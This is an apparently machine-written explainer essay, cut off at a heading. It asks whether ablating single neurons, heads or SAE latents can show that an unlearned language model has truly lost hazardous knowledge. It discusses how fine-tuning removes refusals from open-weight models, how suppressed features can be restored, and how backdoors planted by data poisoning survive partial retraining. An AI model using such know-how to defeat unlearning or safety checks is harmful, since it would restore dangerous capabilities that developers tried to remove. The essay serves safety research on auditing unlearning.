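# Can Ablating Single Units Verify That a Concept Has Been Removed from a Large Neural Network?

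## Units, features, ablation and unlearning: the basic terms

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. The idea comes from data protection, where a person asks a company to delete their records and the company has to undo whatever its model learned from them. AI safety researchers now also use unlearning to try to remove hazardous knowledge from large language models, such as how to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. One possible check that the knowledge is gone is to switch off parts of the network one at a time and see whether any of them still affects how the model handles the subject.

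### Why developers want the knowledge itself removed

Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in place. That matters less while the developer runs the model on its own servers and can filter what goes in and out, but it matters a great deal for open-weight models, because anyone can download their weights (the numbers that are set during training and determine the output). Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, start from the fact that an attacker who has the weights can remove refusal with a little further training, called fine-tuning, because the capability is still there. Techniques meant to resist such tampering have not held up well. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them, according to the November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

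A developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning to that effect, then argues for keeping hazardous text out of the training data. Advanced open-weight models are only several months behind the best proprietary ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Deleting knowledge is appealing because an attacker who then strips out the model's refusal has little to recover. Proud and Fram acknowledge that someone with enough computing power can always train a model from scratch, so the realistic aim is to make recovery require a lot of computing power without damaging related useful skills.

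### Forget set and retain set

In unlearning, the forget set is the data whose knowledge the developer wants removed, and the retain set is the data on which performance should stay intact. In the original version of the problem, which concerned data protection, the forget set is part of the training data and the retain set is the rest. For this case, *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines exact unlearning as producing a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Approximate unlearning requires only that the model come close to this.

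Retraining a large language model for every deletion is usually out of the question, so researchers fall back on approximate methods and on benchmarks, of which WMDP is the standard one for hazardous knowledge, as *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes. Most methods train the model further on two objectives at once. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) gives the combination as

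L = λ · L_forget + (1 − λ) · L_retain

where λ sets the balance. In the simplest version, minimising L_forget makes the forget-set text less probable under the model, and minimising L_retain keeps the retain-set text probable.

When the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge, the forget set is a sample of texts representing a larger body of knowledge, rather than the exact material to delete. A model might express that knowledge in words that appear nowhere in the sample. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as a system that should no longer "exhibit or retain" what the forget set demonstrates. Questioning the model gives evidence about what it exhibits, but what it retains depends on its internals, including its units.

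### What a transformer layer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream starts as a fixed encoding of the token. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

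A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and a head's business is moving information: it takes some of what is in the stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Leaving out normalisation and a constant term, it computes

a = σ(W_in · h + b)

h_new = h + W_out · a

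Here h is the stream, W_in and W_out are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is a simple function applied to each number separately. Each entry of a is the activation of one neuron. Each neuron has one column of W_out, and it adds its activation times that column to the stream. An experimenter can therefore delete one neuron's contribution without changing any other term of the sum at that layer. Later layers compute on the altered sum, so their contributions may change.

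An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted the parts of five models with roughly two to four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

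A unit is any part of a network that an experimenter can target individually, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (explained below). Results for one kind of unit may not hold for another.

### Features, directions and probes

A concept is a property or body of knowledge that people name and that a model can recognise or use, such as French text or the chemistry of nerve agents. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, though papers differ in how they use the word. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reserves it for properties most humans would recognise, while *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any subspace of a model's activations, whether or not it means anything to people. It helps to distinguish concepts from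 features because a concept on a regulator's list may not match a single feature in a network.

Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction, that is, a weighted combination of units. Suppose a layer has just three neurons, and on some token their activations are h = (2, 1, 3). Reading this vector along the first neuron means taking its first number, 2. Now take the direction w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose length is 1. Reading along w means multiplying entry by entry and adding up:

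h·w = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2.0

The two readings happen to be equal here. On another token, with activations (0, 2.5, 3), the reading is 0 for the first neuron but still 2.0 for the direction. A single neuron is a direction with only one non-zero weight, so the first neuron is (1, 0, 0).

Directions matter because networks can represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), and a neuron may then be polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features. The case for directions is stronger still in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so the stream's individual coordinates are no more meaningful than any other directions.

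To find a direction for a given concept, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the concept is present in the input. If the probe is linear, its weights are a direction. Gurnee and colleagues restrict the probe to at most k neurons, so setting k = 1 measures how well a single neuron predicts the concept. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate this with block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word.

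The usual measure of a probe or other detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 meaning guesswork and 1 meaning perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to suppress their output for one input property. In one version, the typical size of that output fell from 0.136 to 0.007, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.853 to 0.851.

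### Sparse autoencoder latents

Neurons come with the network. Researchers can also build a new set of units on top of it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write its two steps as

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

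x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The input x is an activation vector, for example the residual stream at one token. Each entry of f is a latent, and nearly all latents are zero for any given x. Each latent has a column in W_dec, called its decoder direction, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' decoder directions, each weighted by its activation. Training pushes x̂ towards x while penalising the number of active latents. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, aiming for 80 or 160 active at a time.

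Researchers hope that a latent corresponds to one feature more often than a neuron does. But they choose the dictionary size, and the reconstruction is not exact. So unlike a list of neurons, which simply lists the network's parts, a list of latents is one of several possible descriptions of the activations.

### Ablation

Ablation means replacing the activation of a unit or direction with another value and measuring what changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) likens it to lesion studies in neuroscience, where damage to a brain region gives evidence of what that region does. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on a different input.

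To ablate a direction, one subtracts from the vector its component along that direction. For a vector w of length 1 the formula for this projection ablation is

h' = h − (h·w)w

Applied to (1, 0, 0), the formula has the same effect as zero-ablating the first neuron. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses the name "zero-ablation" for the general formula. The table shows what each kind of ablation does to the vector from the earlier example, assuming that the first neuron averages 1.5 and was 0.5 on the other input.

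| Ablation | Vector afterwards | Reading on neuron 1 | Reading along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 2.0 |
| Zero, neuron 1 | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Mean, neuron 1 | (1.5, 1, 3) | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Resample, neuron 1 | (0.5, 1, 3) | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Projection along w | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0.8 | 0 |

Setting the neuron to zero removes only part of the activation's component along w. Projecting out w removes the whole component, but both contributing neurons stay active, one with its sign reversed.

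The choice of replacement value matters. Zero is an arbitrary value that a unit may seldom take in normal use, so using it can push the network into states that never occurred in training. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal, but as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, they delete only what varies across the chosen inputs. For example, an average over only chemistry texts still carries whatever those texts have in common, quite possibly including that they are about chemistry.

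Ablation can do damage by deleting information the network needed and also by inserting false information, which Li and Janson (2024) call spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that hurt the model least. On a simple sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, an early language model, the damage from that best constant was, for the median component, 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation and 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation. Most of the damage from zero ablation on this task therefore came from using zero as the replacement. The choice of replacement does not always change the conclusions, however. Li and Subramani repeated their 2026 zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, and their conclusions held.

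Experimenters also need a way to measure what an ablation changes. Some use accuracy on a task. Others use KL divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after the ablation. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two are identical.

### Locating a concept and auditing its removal

Researchers use unit ablation for two jobs in unlearning, and the jobs call for different inferences.

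One use of ablation is to find where to intervene in the original model, which still has the knowledge. Researchers usually run forget-set and retain-set texts through the model, rank the units by how much more active they are on the forget set, switch off the highest-ranked units, and check whether performance falls on the forget set but holds on the retain set. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks latents by their mean squared activation on forget data minus that on retain data, and marks the decoder directions of the top 64 at each of three layers for suppression, with 64 randomly drawn directions as a control. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) describes a more direct intervention, which selects the latents specific to the forget set and subtracts their contribution from the residual stream while the model runs.

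The other job is auditing. Here somebody has already applied an unlearning method, the model answers forget-set questions badly, and the researcher wants to know what is left. Output tests can't settle this, *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) argues, because they give the same result whether the method deleted a feature or merely suppressed it. Its own test uses latents to try to bring the feature back. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) stays with neurons and estimates how much each one contributes to the target answer before and after unlearning. That separates a neuron that has stopped supporting the answer from one that has started working against it. (The estimate is an attribution score, a cheaper relative of ablation.)

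In locating, a researcher switches off a unit, and if the behaviour gets worse, the unit was involved in it, at least on the prompts tested. In auditing, a developer would be reassured if switching off one unit after another changed nothing related to the concept. But a model that already scores no better than chance on the forget set can hardly score lower, so the auditor has to look for subtler signs, such as a score that rises when a suppressing unit is switched off, or a shift in the next-token probabilities.

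Suppose a developer runs such an audit on an unlearned model and finds that no single neuron, attention head or latent, when switched off, changes how the model handles a hazardous concept. Can the developer conclude that the concept is gone, even in a large network, where it may be spread across many units, split into several narrower features, or backed up elsewhere?

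## What counts as removing a concept

Xue and colleagues note that a model can pass one test of unlearning and fail another. One reason is that the tests check different claims about what it means for a concept to be gone. At least five such claims are standard, though the short names used for them below are not.

| Name | Claim | What the auditor has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The output no longer shows the concept | The inputs tested |
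| Unreadability | No probe of a stated class reads the concept from the activations | The class of probe and the layers |
| No quick repair | No small internal change restores the concept | Which changes count as small |
| Full relearning cost | Teaching the concept again costs as much as teaching it to a model that never learned it | The training method, the data and the comparison model |
| Retraining equivalence | The model is indistinguishable from one trained without the data | Which data |

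Each claim is meaningful only when the last column is filled in. Silence, for example, can be limited to particular wordings. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested unlearned models on the wordings used in their training and then on new paraphrases. Some models matched a retrained model on the training wordings but still showed knowledge of the facts on the paraphrases. The paraphrase test rejected 77–87% of the models produced by methods that train on a forget loss.

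Retraining equivalence has a formal version. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), so the comparison is between distributions of weights. Write A(D) for the model that training algorithm A produces from dataset D, S for the forget set, and U for the unlearned model. Then for every set R of possible weights,

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. Setting ε and δ to zero makes the distributions identical. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that this definition only describes "untraining", which undoes the effect of the particular examples in S. To unlearn a concept, one has to match a model trained without S_full, meaning every example of the concept in the training data. If a dataset contains many circles and the forget set contains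 two of them, a model retrained without those two will still recognise circles.

The gap between S and S_full can be very large in practice. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in image classifiers by stamping a trigger on 1% of the training images and relabelling them, so that the trigger controlled the trained network's output. They then assumed a defender who knows only a tenth of the poisoned images. Retraining from scratch without that tenth is perfect untraining, yet the attack still worked 76–100% of the time, depending on the trigger.

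### Which claims follow from which

Retraining equivalence is the strongest claim, provided the data left out of retraining include every example of the concept. If unlearned and never-taught models have the same distribution of weights, every measurement on them also has the same distribution. Relearning the concept therefore takes as much training as learning it for the first time. Retraining equivalence doesn't quite imply the other claims, because an equivalent model is only as silent, unreadable and hard to repair as a never-taught one. A language model that has never seen a particular phone number might still produce it, because it has learned the format of phone numbers.

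If relearning a concept takes as much training as learning it from scratch, there is no quick repair that training could find, because training would have found it. If no quick repair exists, the concept is also absent from the model's current behavior, provided that leaving the model unchanged counts as the smallest possible repair. Probes' failure to detect the concept in a set of activations implies the same absence only if the class of probes is broad enough to include whatever the rest of the network computes from those activations, and the class of linear probes is not.

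A model's failure to output a concept does not show that the concept has been removed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this by taking any model and adding to its hidden layer all the features of the original model, connected to the output by weights of zero. The outputs stay the same on every input, so any score based on outputs also stays the same, but a linear probe can recover everything it could recover from the original. A cruder example is deleting a classifier's output unit for one class, which reduces accuracy on that class to zero without changing any hidden layer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) similarly argues that, in language models, suppressing an output depends on the decoder, which turns hidden states into outputs, while erasing the knowledge depends on the layers that compute those states.

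A model can perfectly imitate the outputs of a model that was never taught a concept and still relearn that concept faster. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports that a knowledgeable model trained to copy a never-taught model's outputs relearned the missing material much faster than the model it copied. A copy that started from random weights relearned at close to the never-taught model's speed, but it doesn't meet the standard of retraining equivalence because a different training procedure produced its weights.

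Probing a network for a concept also doesn't show whether the concept can be restored. Suppose someone sets to zero the few weights through which a feature enters a network and leaves the later weights unchanged. If nothing else in the input predicts the feature, no probe can find it in the activations, but putting those few weights back restores it completely. A particular repair can also fail while a flexible probe still reads the concept, as happened in the autoencoder experiments described below.

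The two criteria that are hardest to separate by experiment are that no quick repair restores the concept and that relearning it takes as much training as learning it from scratch. They should be kept separate because an auditor usually tests changes to one unit or one weight at a time, whereas fine-tuning can change every weight slightly. The auditor would therefore miss a repair that needs many small changes, but fine-tuning would find it.

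### Why a probe needs a never-taught control

A probe might find a concept in a model that never learned it, so finding the concept with the same probe after unlearning does not prove that the concept survived.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models give different input texts different hidden states from initialisation onwards, and presents an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from the activations. If a concept is a property of the text, such as whether it is about nerve agents, a powerful enough probe could therefore in principle read it even from a network with random weights. Calling a concept unreadable only makes sense for a limited class of probes.

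A model with random weights can't supply knowledge that isn't in the prompt, so probing for such knowledge raises different concerns. The model may work out the answer from related things it still knows, or the probe may learn it from its own training examples. A probe can also succeed for trivial reasons. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), unlearning stopped four out of eight small models from reciting a memorised secret, and a probe scored a perfect 1.000 on all eight. Each model held only one secret, so the probe had a single positive example and could hardly fail.

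The remedy is to run the same probe on models that never saw the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried 14 methods of removing the handwritten digit 3 from small networks, and retrained five networks without any 3s to establish a normal range of probe scores. Almost every method cut accuracy on 3s to 0.6% or less, so accuracy could not be used to rank them. Probes could still find the 3s in the retrained networks, presumably because a 3 resembles digits those networks were trained on, so a probe score of zero was the wrong target. Deleting the output unit left every probe score unchanged. Methods based on gradients left the digit easier to recover than in the retrained networks. Edits that project out directions left it harder to recover, which also reveals that the network was altered. None of the approximate methods scored within the normal range on every probe.

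Those were image classifiers, and retraining a large language model five times would take much more computation. For hazardous biology, the closest thing to a control is a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They offer the models as a test bed for unlearning research.

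Their work also shows that an absolute score can mislead. WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the standard benchmark, gives four options per question, so blind guessing scores 25%. But always picking the longest option scores 46%, so a model that knows nothing about the subject could still appear to have kept a good deal. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also found that the filtered models could answer well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model that was never taught these facts can still use them when they are in the prompt, so an audit that supplies them would find "retained" knowledge that the model never had.

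The same logic applies to repairs and relearning. *Position* (2026) recommends running recovery tests on both the unlearned model and a retrained reference model, because only a difference between their results is evidence that the unlearned model retained some of the concept.

### Where hazardous biology ends

Anyone building a control model has to decide what to leave out of its training data. This is fairly clear for a person's medical records but not for hazardous biology. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that the formulas of toxic molecules can be derived from a high-school chemistry curriculum, and that deleting high-school chemistry to prevent this would be far too broad. An exclusion can also be too narrow. The paper describes an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but with people's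 own photographs that included him. When asked for Mickey Mouse, it still produced something that looked like him.

O'Brien and colleagues used two filters to remove text about biological threats from training data. The strong filter dropped documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a later stage. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the later stage a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored many of them, so only 4.96% were removed. Both filters are reasonable interpretations of "text about biological threats", yet in the later stage the strong filter removed nearly twice as much as the weak one.

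The evaluation has the same problem. One WMDP-Bio question asks which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which gene therapy researchers also need to know. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology questions to check that the model had kept its knowledge of ordinary biology, but left out virology and medical genomics because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That choice is understandable, but a model could lose all of its harmless knowledge of virology without scoring lower on these questions.

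Some capabilities may have no boundary. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to concepts with an identifiable set of training examples, and give edge detection as an example of something many different images could teach. An auditor who ablates a neuron and sees answers about viruses change has to settle whether hazardous knowledge has a boundary before deciding whether the neuron counts as evidence of it.

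### A suppressed feature that one number brings back

All of these difficulties are easier to study in a network where the concept has an exact definition. One such network is the small autoencoder on which Samanta and colleagues ran most of their experiments. It takes 16 input features, compresses them to four numbers and tries to reconstruct the original 16:

h = E · x

x̂ = ReLU(U · h + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, with a magnitude between 0.2 and 1. Two features, A and B, enter the hidden state in exactly opposite directions, so together they contribute e_B(x_B − x_A), where e_B is B's column of E.

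After training the network to reconstruct its inputs, Samanta and colleagues added a penalty on the B output and trained further, with E held fixed. The B output became almost entirely inactive, and its AUROC for detecting B averaged 0.505 over 100 such networks, which is about chance level. They then restored a single number, B's entry in b, to its value before suppression, and AUROC rose to 0.815. With the detection threshold set on separate data to allow about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. This partial recovery requires a saved copy of the old value, which an outside attacker might not have.

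The repair works because suppression had mostly hidden the signal below the ReLU's threshold. For an input containing only B, with magnitude m, the number that goes into the ReLU is

z_B = q_B · m + b_B

where q_B measures how strongly B drives its own output. It was still positive in all 100 networks. Suppose q_B is 1 and suppression has pushed b_B down to −1.2. An input with B at 0.8 gives −0.4, which the ReLU turns into zero. Raise b_B back to 0 and the output is 0.8. An input with A at 0.8 gives −0.8 and stays silent, as it should.

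The experimenters fixed E before any training, so even a control network that had never learned to report B would have had B in its hidden state. A probe on h would have found B in either network, so it could not have shown whether the network had retained B. The surviving positive q_B is better evidence, since output weights never trained on B would have no reason to respond positively to it in all 100 networks.

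Samanta and colleagues tried a second repair, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value so that a hidden negative score would show up as a positive one. It fails badly, although the idea looks sensible.

| Network | AUROC for B | Squared error, B present | Squared error, B absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0.505 | 0.397 | 0.000 |
| Bias restored | 0.815 | 0.223 | 0.001 |
| Absolute value | 0.159 | 0.229 | 0.912 |

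The two repairs look equally good on inputs that contain B, but the absolute value also produces large outputs on many inputs without B. In the worked example, B at 0.8 now gives 0.4, but A at 0.8 gives 2.0, so the "B detector" responds more strongly to A than to B. An auditor who tested only inputs containing B would have wrongly reported a recovery.

The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. An intervention that makes the model mention pathogens in every reply will also make it mention them more when asked about pathogens. Samanta and colleagues raised the output bias of the suppressed token in a toy transformer, and the token's average probability rose from 0.0031 to 0.0035. They don't count this as recovery, because raising a token's bias necessarily raises its probability on every input.

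Removing B's direction from the hidden state, instead of suppressing the output, brought the AUROC for B to 0.499. However, it also more than doubled the error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0457, because A lies along the same line. Suppressing the output had left A's error unchanged.

There is a general bound behind this. Let u and v be the directions of A and B, each of length 1, with cosine ρ between them, and look for a linear map P that keeps A (Pu = u) and deletes B (Pv = 0). Write u as ρv + √(1−ρ²)·s, with s at right angles to v and of length 1. Applying P to both sides gives u = √(1−ρ²)·Ps, so P must stretch s by a factor of

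1 / √(1−ρ²)

The map stretches any other feature or noise along s by the same factor, which is only 1.15 when ρ is −0.5, but 2.3 at −0.9 and 7.1 at −0.99. At −1, no such map exists. Linear erasure methods have the same limitation. They guarantee a different property, that linear predictors can't recover B.

The experimenters imposed exactly opposite directions, which are a special case. When they let 1,200 networks learn their own directions, the share with nearly opposite ones (a cosine below −0.9) ranged from 13 in 240 to 116 in 240, rising as A and B appeared together less often. The bias repair doesn't depend on opposite directions, since restoring the bias still gave an AUROC of 0.811 with A and B at right angles. Networks that had learned their own encoders recovered less, from 0.540 to 0.658.

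The repair stopped working once suppression could also change the encoder. When E trained at the same rate as the output weights, the length of B's column shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, restoring the bias gave 0.501, and the score of a linear probe on the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Training only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B, also shrank the column to 0.0025, so the penalty on B was not needed. Since B is independent of the other features, its contribution to the hidden state only adds noise to their outputs, and training removes it. The column kept its full length when B was set to zero in the training inputs.

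A more flexible probe built from decision trees still detected B in the networks with trainable encoders, even though B counted as removed by the bias repair and the linear probe. The tree-based probe's AUROC was 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. Complete removal would give 0.5 in this setting, because the features are independent and a column of zeros would leave nothing to find. The remaining signal was faint, and the same kind of probe scored 0.502 when the experimenters added noise at 10% of the hidden state's original typical size.

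## What a single-unit ablation can and cannot show

Suppose no single ablation changes how an unlearned model handles a concept. To conclude that the concept is gone, the auditor has to assume at least five things:

1. The auditor has identified the relevant units.
2. Ablating a unit removes its whole contribution.
3. No other unit carries the same concept.
4. The rest of the network does not compensate for the missing unit.
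5. The test inputs cover the concept.

If all five conditions hold and no ablation has an effect, the model does not have the concept. If it did, one of the tested units would carry it. Ablating that unit would remove everything it contributes, nothing else would supply the same information, and the effect would appear on at least one test input.

Even then, the conclusion holds only for concepts that the model uses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' construction, which adds a model's old features to its hidden layer with output weights of zero, would pass the test, because ablating those features can't change the model's output. A full set of null results could therefore establish at most that the concept plays no part in the model's current behaviour, which is close to silence, the weakest of the five claims about removal.

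### How each assumption can fail

An auditor can easily list every neuron, so identifying the relevant units mostly means choosing the right kind of unit. A concept may lie along a direction rather than in any one neuron. *Causal Abstraction* points out that ordinary interventions replace whatever normally sets a variable's value, so they can't isolate a quantity spread over overlapping sets of neurons. Neurons can still be useful units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, so a description that uses neurons need not involve more units than one that uses latents.

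Some ablations, such as mean ablation, leave part of a unit's contribution in place. Ablating a neuron only at the last token also leaves whatever it added to the residual stream at earlier tokens, and attention heads can still carry this to the last token.

The assumptions about other units and about compensation correspond to two old puzzles in the philosophy of causation, which Mueller (2024) explains with a standard example in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would still break without one of the rocks, so neither throw alone makes a difference to whether it breaks. A network with two working copies of a feature is similar. In preemption, a variant, Suzy's rock gets there first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. This resembles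 a network in which a backup becomes active after the ablation.

Causal dependence also does not always pass along a chain. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one unit can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first affecting the output.

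The result of an ablation also depends on the test inputs, even when the auditor has the right units. The study of Llama-3.1-8B described below found six neurons that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing all six has little effect after "to give you an", presumably because the phrase already makes "example" likely. An auditor who tested only stock phrases like this one would wrongly conclude that the six neurons do nothing.

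### Two copies of a neuron

Redundancy is the most serious of these problems for single-unit tests. Suppose neurons A1 and A2 both have activation 1 on texts about nerve agents and 0 on everything else, and the output of a later neuron that combines them determines how the model responds. The effect of ablating A1 then depends on how the later neuron combines the two activations.

| Output of the later neuron | Nothing ablated | A1 ablated | Both ablated |
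|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, capped at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum minus 1, never below 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating A1 or A2 alone has no effect with the capped sum, but destroys the behaviour with the last rule. The concept is spread over two neurons in both cases, so the test fails when one neuron can replace the other, not whenever a concept is spread over several neurons.

If an output is the average of k neurons that contribute equally, each neuron accounts for 1/k of it. With a thousand neurons, ablating one changes the output by 0.1%, and an experimenter who ignores effects that small would record no effect. Mueller thought in 2024 that contributions in neural networks usually add up like this, and noted that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model.

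The general rule uses two definitions. A set of units is sufficient if the behaviour survives when the experimenter keeps that set and removes all other units within a stated scope, such as the neurons of certain layers. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. Now assume that removing more units never restores a behaviour. Then:

*Removing a set of units disables the behaviour exactly when the set contains at least one member of every minimal sufficient set.*

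The proof takes two steps. If the removed units include no member of some minimal sufficient set, that set stays intact, and the other remaining units don't suppress the behaviour, so it survives. If the removed units include a member of every minimal sufficient set, none stays intact and the behaviour disappears. So ablating one unit is enough only if every minimal sufficient set contains that unit. Under the capped sum, the minimal sufficient sets are {A1} and {A2}, which share no unit, so ablating one unit is not enough. Under the last rule, the only minimal sufficient set is {A1, A2}, so ablating either unit removes the behaviour.

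Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove a two-way version of this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. The smallest sufficient set is also the smallest set that includes a member of every disabling set. Finding this set is NP-complete in general, although modern solvers can often find it in practice. In their experiments on small image classifiers, they searched for disabling sets of at most three units.

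They also give an example in which the assumption fails. A network has to output the bit x₂, and it does this by taking the exclusive-or of three units that carry x₂, x₁ and x₁, so the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing one copy makes the network fail, and removing the other as well makes it work again. The assumption also fails in an unlearned model that has kept a concept and only gained a unit that suppresses it, since removing that unit brings the concept back.

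*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a philosophical remedy for overdetermination, which is to hold part of the situation fixed while varying the rest. In the two-copy network, the auditor would switch A2 off and keep it off, and ablating A1 would then have an effect. But the auditor has to know about A2 first. Mueller suggests that preemption is easier to handle, because an experimenter can ablate the units already found and see which new ones start to matter. With overdetermination, the experimenter has no such clue about which other units to test.

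### Early experiments on single neurons

Researchers encountered redundancy well before current language models. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent language model with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on that unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues inferred from this small gap that the unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value also made the model write reviews with the corresponding sentiment.

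Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked this by deleting the sentiment neuron. On IMDB, a classifier trained on all the units scored 92.28%, and one trained without the neuron scored 91.77%. On a set of short film reviews, the classifier scored slightly higher without the neuron (91.87%) than with it (91.76%). They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of these scored higher on the short reviews than the sentiment neuron did alone. The neuron was therefore not necessary for classifying sentiment, even though it was nearly sufficient by itself.

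Their ablation was limited, though, because they dropped the neuron from the inputs of a newly trained classifier and didn't switch it off while the language model was running. The result shows that other units also held the information, but not that the model would have used them. Later work on language models moved from neurons to directions. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, found that a single direction in activation space mostly captures sentiment, and that intervening on it changes what the models do.

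In image classifiers, researchers asked whether units that respond mainly to one class, such as dogs, matter more than others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. They then ablated units one by one and compared selectivity with the damage. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

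That would suggest that selective units are unimportant, but single ablations may have been the wrong test. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study that got the same result with single ablations but a different one with cumulative ablations, which suggested that selectivity helps. Morcos and colleagues had suggested that redundancy could arise from dropout, a common training technique that switches off random units. Training with dropout can lead a network to store several copies of the same information, but no more than the dropout rate calls for. The network would then withstand ablations up to roughly that rate and deteriorate beyond it. They saw this pattern in networks trained on random labels.

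The choice of measurement can also hide an ablation's effect. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, cite a finding that ablating class-selective units can lower accuracy on some classes and raise it on others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. An auditor who checked only average accuracy could miss a unit that matters to one concept.

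### Groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

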